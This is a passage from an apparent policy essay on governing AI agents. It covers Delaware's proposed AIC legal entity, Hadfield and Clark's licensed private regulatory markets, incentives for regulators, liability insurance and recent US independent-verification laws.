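Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that without such an entity, autonomous businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, so he has an interest in the framework's success. In 2023, he argued that the laws of several states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge.

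A state committee would approve each AIC for a test of up to 24 months, and the program would end after 30 months. AICs could not go into banking. Under the draft's definitions, they could test their services only on organizations. They would have to tell each counterparty that the test was temporary and that Delaware did not endorse it, and explain where to complain.

If an AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted, the member would not be liable solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. This would block the claim that follows most naturally from DeMott's view of AI as a tool. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by letting it operate outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known it was doing so.

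The draft is less clear about a loss bigger than the AIC's funds. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 met the capital requirement and then caused the $400,000 loss. Under one clause, the member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being its member. Other clauses require the member to keep adding capital whenever the AIC falls short, and let creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these clauses would make the member cover the missing $300,000 and also restore the minimum capital. A court would have to reconcile the clauses, and its ruling would determine whether the member had limited liability in any useful sense. The draft allows insurance but doesn't require it.

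The AIC would also be presumed to know any fact that its agent holds or can derive from its training, which is close to the result that worries Mik.

Quinn points out that many of the records companies submit to the program would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On November 19, Quinn reported that no one had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

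President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a law that would give AI agents a form of personhood that Hadfield and colleagues liken to the A-corp. The country's Congress was considering it in August 2026. But in the US, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Such laws may not stop a human-owned company from letting an AI agent manage it, because the legal person would be the company.

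## Regulatory markets: licensed private regulators for AI

A register identifies who is behind an agent, and liability rules determine who pays for the harm it does, but neither sets a standard for how safe the agent must be or checks that it meets one. Hadfield proposes that governments decide what results they want and license private companies to compete at achieving them. She calls this a regulatory market, and the licensed companies regulatory service providers.

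Hadfield introduced regulatory markets in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* as a way to regulate a fast-changing global economy. She later applied the idea to AI with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint finished in December 2019, used the example of commercial drones whose image-recognition software an attacker could fool. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), an article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, extended the idea to the most advanced AI models. Both authors have had ties to companies that such a market would regulate.

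### What governments and industry lack

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, and move too slowly to keep such rules current. They call this the technical deficit. In 2023, for instance, President Biden ordered developers to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hadfield points out that the order didn't specify which tests to run.

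Governments have often left the details of regulation to industry. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to have a risk-management system, but private standard-setting bodies decide much of what it must contain. This creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit, because how much risk to accept in return for more useful AI is a political choice, and voters can't remove a standards committee.

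China is a partial exception. A standard from its government-authorized standards body requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown. So a government can write precise technical rules quickly, but it may not know whether the rules are good.

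The two authors also doubt that public agencies will invent the tools regulators need. Companies spend billions making AI more capable because they expect to profit, while safety made up only 2% of AI research, according to a 2024 estimate the authors cite. If developers had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of testing and controlling AI, including AI that monitors other AI.

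### How the market would work

In a regulatory market, the government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring tools that discriminate unlawfully. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Companies that build or use AI must sign up with one of them. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, checks that its clients meet them and may fine those that don't. A client in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government.

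Providers are supposed to compete on price and convenience, because the license sets the results they must achieve. If a provider's clients fall short of those results, the government can suspend or revoke its license.

Suppose the government allows AI agents at most 1 unauthorized payment in 10,000 and requires every business that runs payment agents to hire a provider. Provider A requires its clients to cap each agent's spending and have a human approve any payment to a new recipient. Provider B lets agents pay freely but uses its own AI to block suspicious transactions. B's method is less trouble for clients, so B attracts more business. After a year, government auditors examine the results.

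| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by clients' agents | 20 million | 50 million |
| Unauthorized payments | 1,400 | 15,000 |
| Rate per 10,000 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Government's decision | License continues | License suspended |

B's clients must now move to A or another licensed provider, or stop using payment agents. The government never had to decide whether spending caps work better than AI monitoring. If a third provider matched A's results without asking humans so often, it could take A's clients.

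The government needs good data, though. B's clients might attract more fraudsters than A's, so auditors would have to work out how much of the difference was B's fault. Hadfield and Clark suggest random audits of transactions to detect money laundering, and similar audits could work here if the samples were large enough. In a random sample of 10,000 payments, B's clients would average three unauthorized ones, but about one time in five the auditors would find one or none, and B would appear to comply. With a sample of 100,000, B would almost never appear to comply.

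Regulated companies must be able to switch between private regulators. If there were only two regulators, suspending one would give the other a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share, and Hadfield would require regulators to let clients take their data with them. Neither measure helps if there are too few clients to support several regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, which is a serious limitation for the most advanced models.

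A 2007 law gave England and Wales a version of this system for lawyers by creating a board that oversees the regulators of lawyers instead of the lawyers themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield counted nine approved regulators but found little competition or innovation among them. Most regulators were tied to a professional title such as solicitor or barrister, so a lawyer who wanted to switch regulators might have had to retrain.

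Providers could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven that oversee facial recognition. Some check whether the training data represents all groups, others run statistical tests on the results, and one uses human juries. A country that distrusted juries could license the other six. A developer would pick a provider licensed wherever it wanted to sell, and countries wouldn't have to agree on a single standard. Medical device regulation already works partly like this. Five countries, including the US and Japan, accept a single report from an approved private auditor, and the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But governments in that program may prescribe detailed methods as well as outcomes, and Hadfield and Clark thought it too early to judge whether the audits worked.

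Hadfield also compares her model to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US securities brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and a firm it expels can't stay in the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve those rules and oversees how FINRA enforces them. However, FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC doesn't judge it by outcomes. Hadfield notes that some scholars think it has become too much like a government agency to bring the benefits of a private one. FINRA is good evidence that a private body can discipline an industry under public supervision, but not that competing regulators would do better.

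### Licenses for AI agents

In their chapter, Hadfield and Koh mention the option of requiring licenses for sensitive work, similar to the occupational licenses that people hold. For example, a developer would have to train an agent in specified ways before it could help run critical infrastructure. Governments might also confine agents to approved platforms where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh ask, without answering, whether some agents are too dangerous to allow into markets.

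A regulatory market is one way to run such a licensing system. Competing providers could test agents against outcomes set by the government, and counterparties could check the license in a register. But an agent's abilities can change much faster than a lawyer's, because the developer can replace the model behind it overnight. Hadfield raises a related problem with testing models from outside, since a developer may later change the model in ways that invalidate the results. An agent's license would have to specify which changes require a new test.

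### Would providers compete by being lenient?

Developers would choose their own regulators and may prefer lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies illustrate the risk. US regulators used the agencies' ratings to decide which bonds banks could buy, and from the 1970s the bonds' issuers paid for the ratings. Clark and Hadfield cite a study by Baghai and Becker that found Standard & Poor's recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. In the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with the highest rating fell to junk status very quickly.

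Hadfield replies that her model limits how lenient a provider can be, because its market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed. She expects providers to be easier to supervise than AI companies. There would be fewer of them, they would have to hand over data as a condition of their license, and each would have reason to expose a rival that cheated. She concludes that the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is "probably not higher and may well be lower" than with public regulators.

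This argument depends on the government noticing failures and acting on them. The SEC had shielded the rating agencies from lawsuits, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. Banks and regulators also relied on the ratings so heavily that a threat to withdraw approval was hardly credible. A government might also hesitate to suspend Provider B, whose clients run most of the payment agents in the example.

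Hadfield and Clark draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing's own staff and supervised them poorly. An independent private regulator would have removed Boeing's direct conflict of interest, but the agency would still have needed the money and the will to supervise that regulator. They accept that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". They also see the opposite danger, that legislators could respond to a major accident by dictating methods, which would undermine the private regulators' authority.

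*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how governments should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Skipping safety work helps a company reach the market first but risks a disaster. The most interesting cases are those in which companies would skip this work if left alone, society would prefer them not to, and a good regulator could deter them.

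The paper compares two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Good tests cost a regulator 1, the government pays 1.2, and a regulator that doesn't invest in good tests catches no unsafe companies. The table gives a regulator's profit when companies behave safely only under a regulator with good tests.

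| | Regulator invests | Regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator whose tests deter unsafe behavior has no one to catch, so it doesn't recover the cost of the tests. Regulators therefore stop investing in tests, and companies stop being careful. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that deters unsafe behavior still gets paid, while one that doesn't invest misses unsafe companies and has to return the money.

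Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and companies became safer, although some regulators later grew complacent. They also modeled a government that regulated companies directly and was just as good at catching unsafe ones. Direct regulation eliminated unsafe behavior in the cases described above, but it also slowed companies down where society would have gained from taking the risk. The regulatory market slowed companies less in those situations, because regulators stopped investing where they couldn't deter anyone.

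Losing a license works much like having a payment taken back, so the study gives Hadfield's proposal some support. In the model, however, the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator misses. The government also pays the regulators, whereas Hadfield's regulators would earn fees from their clients. Bova and colleagues expect that if the market sets these fees, AI companies will pay more to regulators they think will judge them favorably.

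### The case for insurance instead

The research institute LawAI makes the same objection to recent US legislation in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay first published by AI Frontiers. It argues that verifiers have a financial reason to lower their standards when developers select and pay them, and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer would then risk losing its own capital if its assessment was wrong.

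Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. An insurer that covers the whole loss would pay an average of $5 million a year. If it wrongly puts the chance at 0.2% and charges $1 million, it loses an average of $4 million a year, so it has a financial reason not to be too lenient, even though the developer picks it. A verifier that makes the same mistake for a $1 million fee keeps the fee unless the government or a court penalizes it.

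Insurance is weaker against the largest disasters because an insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it can be made to pay. The owner of an agent with too little money has the same weak incentive. Insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable, while regulation can address other harms. A government could require developers to have both insurance and a licensed private regulator.

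### Measuring rare catastrophes

Unauthorized payments are common enough to count, but a catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose the government would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a given model causes one. To show with 95% confidence that the true risk was lower, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, added up across similar models, and developers would have replaced those models many times by then.

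One of Hadfield and Clark's main examples, the use of AI to make biological weapons, is a risk of this kind. They propose that an expert group license red-teaming companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more. This is a sensible start, but with no record of attacks to count, the experts would have to judge the companies by the quality of their tests. They would need much of the technical knowledge that governments lack, and that lack was the reason for using private regulators.

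The authors acknowledge that governments would have to hire more technical experts. In their drone example, they suggest that officials test a provider's procedures by trying to break into the software it oversees. For biological weapons, officials could give providers a model already known to be dangerous and see which providers notice. This would measure how well providers detect known dangers, but not how well they detect dangers that nobody has thought of.

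### Verification laws in the United States

US legislators have taken up the idea under the name independent verification organizations (IVOs). The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Hadfield is a senior advisor to Fathom, which promotes these bills, so she has a stake in their success.

Fathom backed California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, along with a related bill, AB 1405, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The AI Frontiers essay, which says that SB 813 failed this session, describes it as protecting developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited.

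SB 813 sets criteria for designating IVOs, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. Neither StateScoop nor Xinhua reports that SB 813 requires developers to hire an IVO, or that the signed version protects developers from lawsuits. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would set separate rules while national and international standards were still developing.

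In July 2026, Illinois required major developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits. Connecticut's law, passed in the spring, creates a pilot program in which a state agency may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

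| | Must developers use a verifier? | What the government decides | What developers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Connecticut | Apparently not | Which IVOs to approve | Help in court, but not full protection |
| California | No such duty reported | Who qualifies as an IVO or auditor | No legal protection reported |
| Illinois | Yes, if they are major frontier developers | That an audit takes place every year | Compliance with the law |
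| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Yes, if they are among the largest | Which IVOs to license | Compliance with the law |

The main difference from Hadfield's model is what the verifiers check. California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would audit developers' efforts to manage risk. Under either, a business with the right procedures could pass even if its agents made 3 unauthorized payments in every 10,000. In Hadfield's model, the private regulator would lose its license over that result.

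Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. If the new version keeps the IVOs, they will have no federal outcome to measure developers against, and private companies could again decide how much risk is acceptable.
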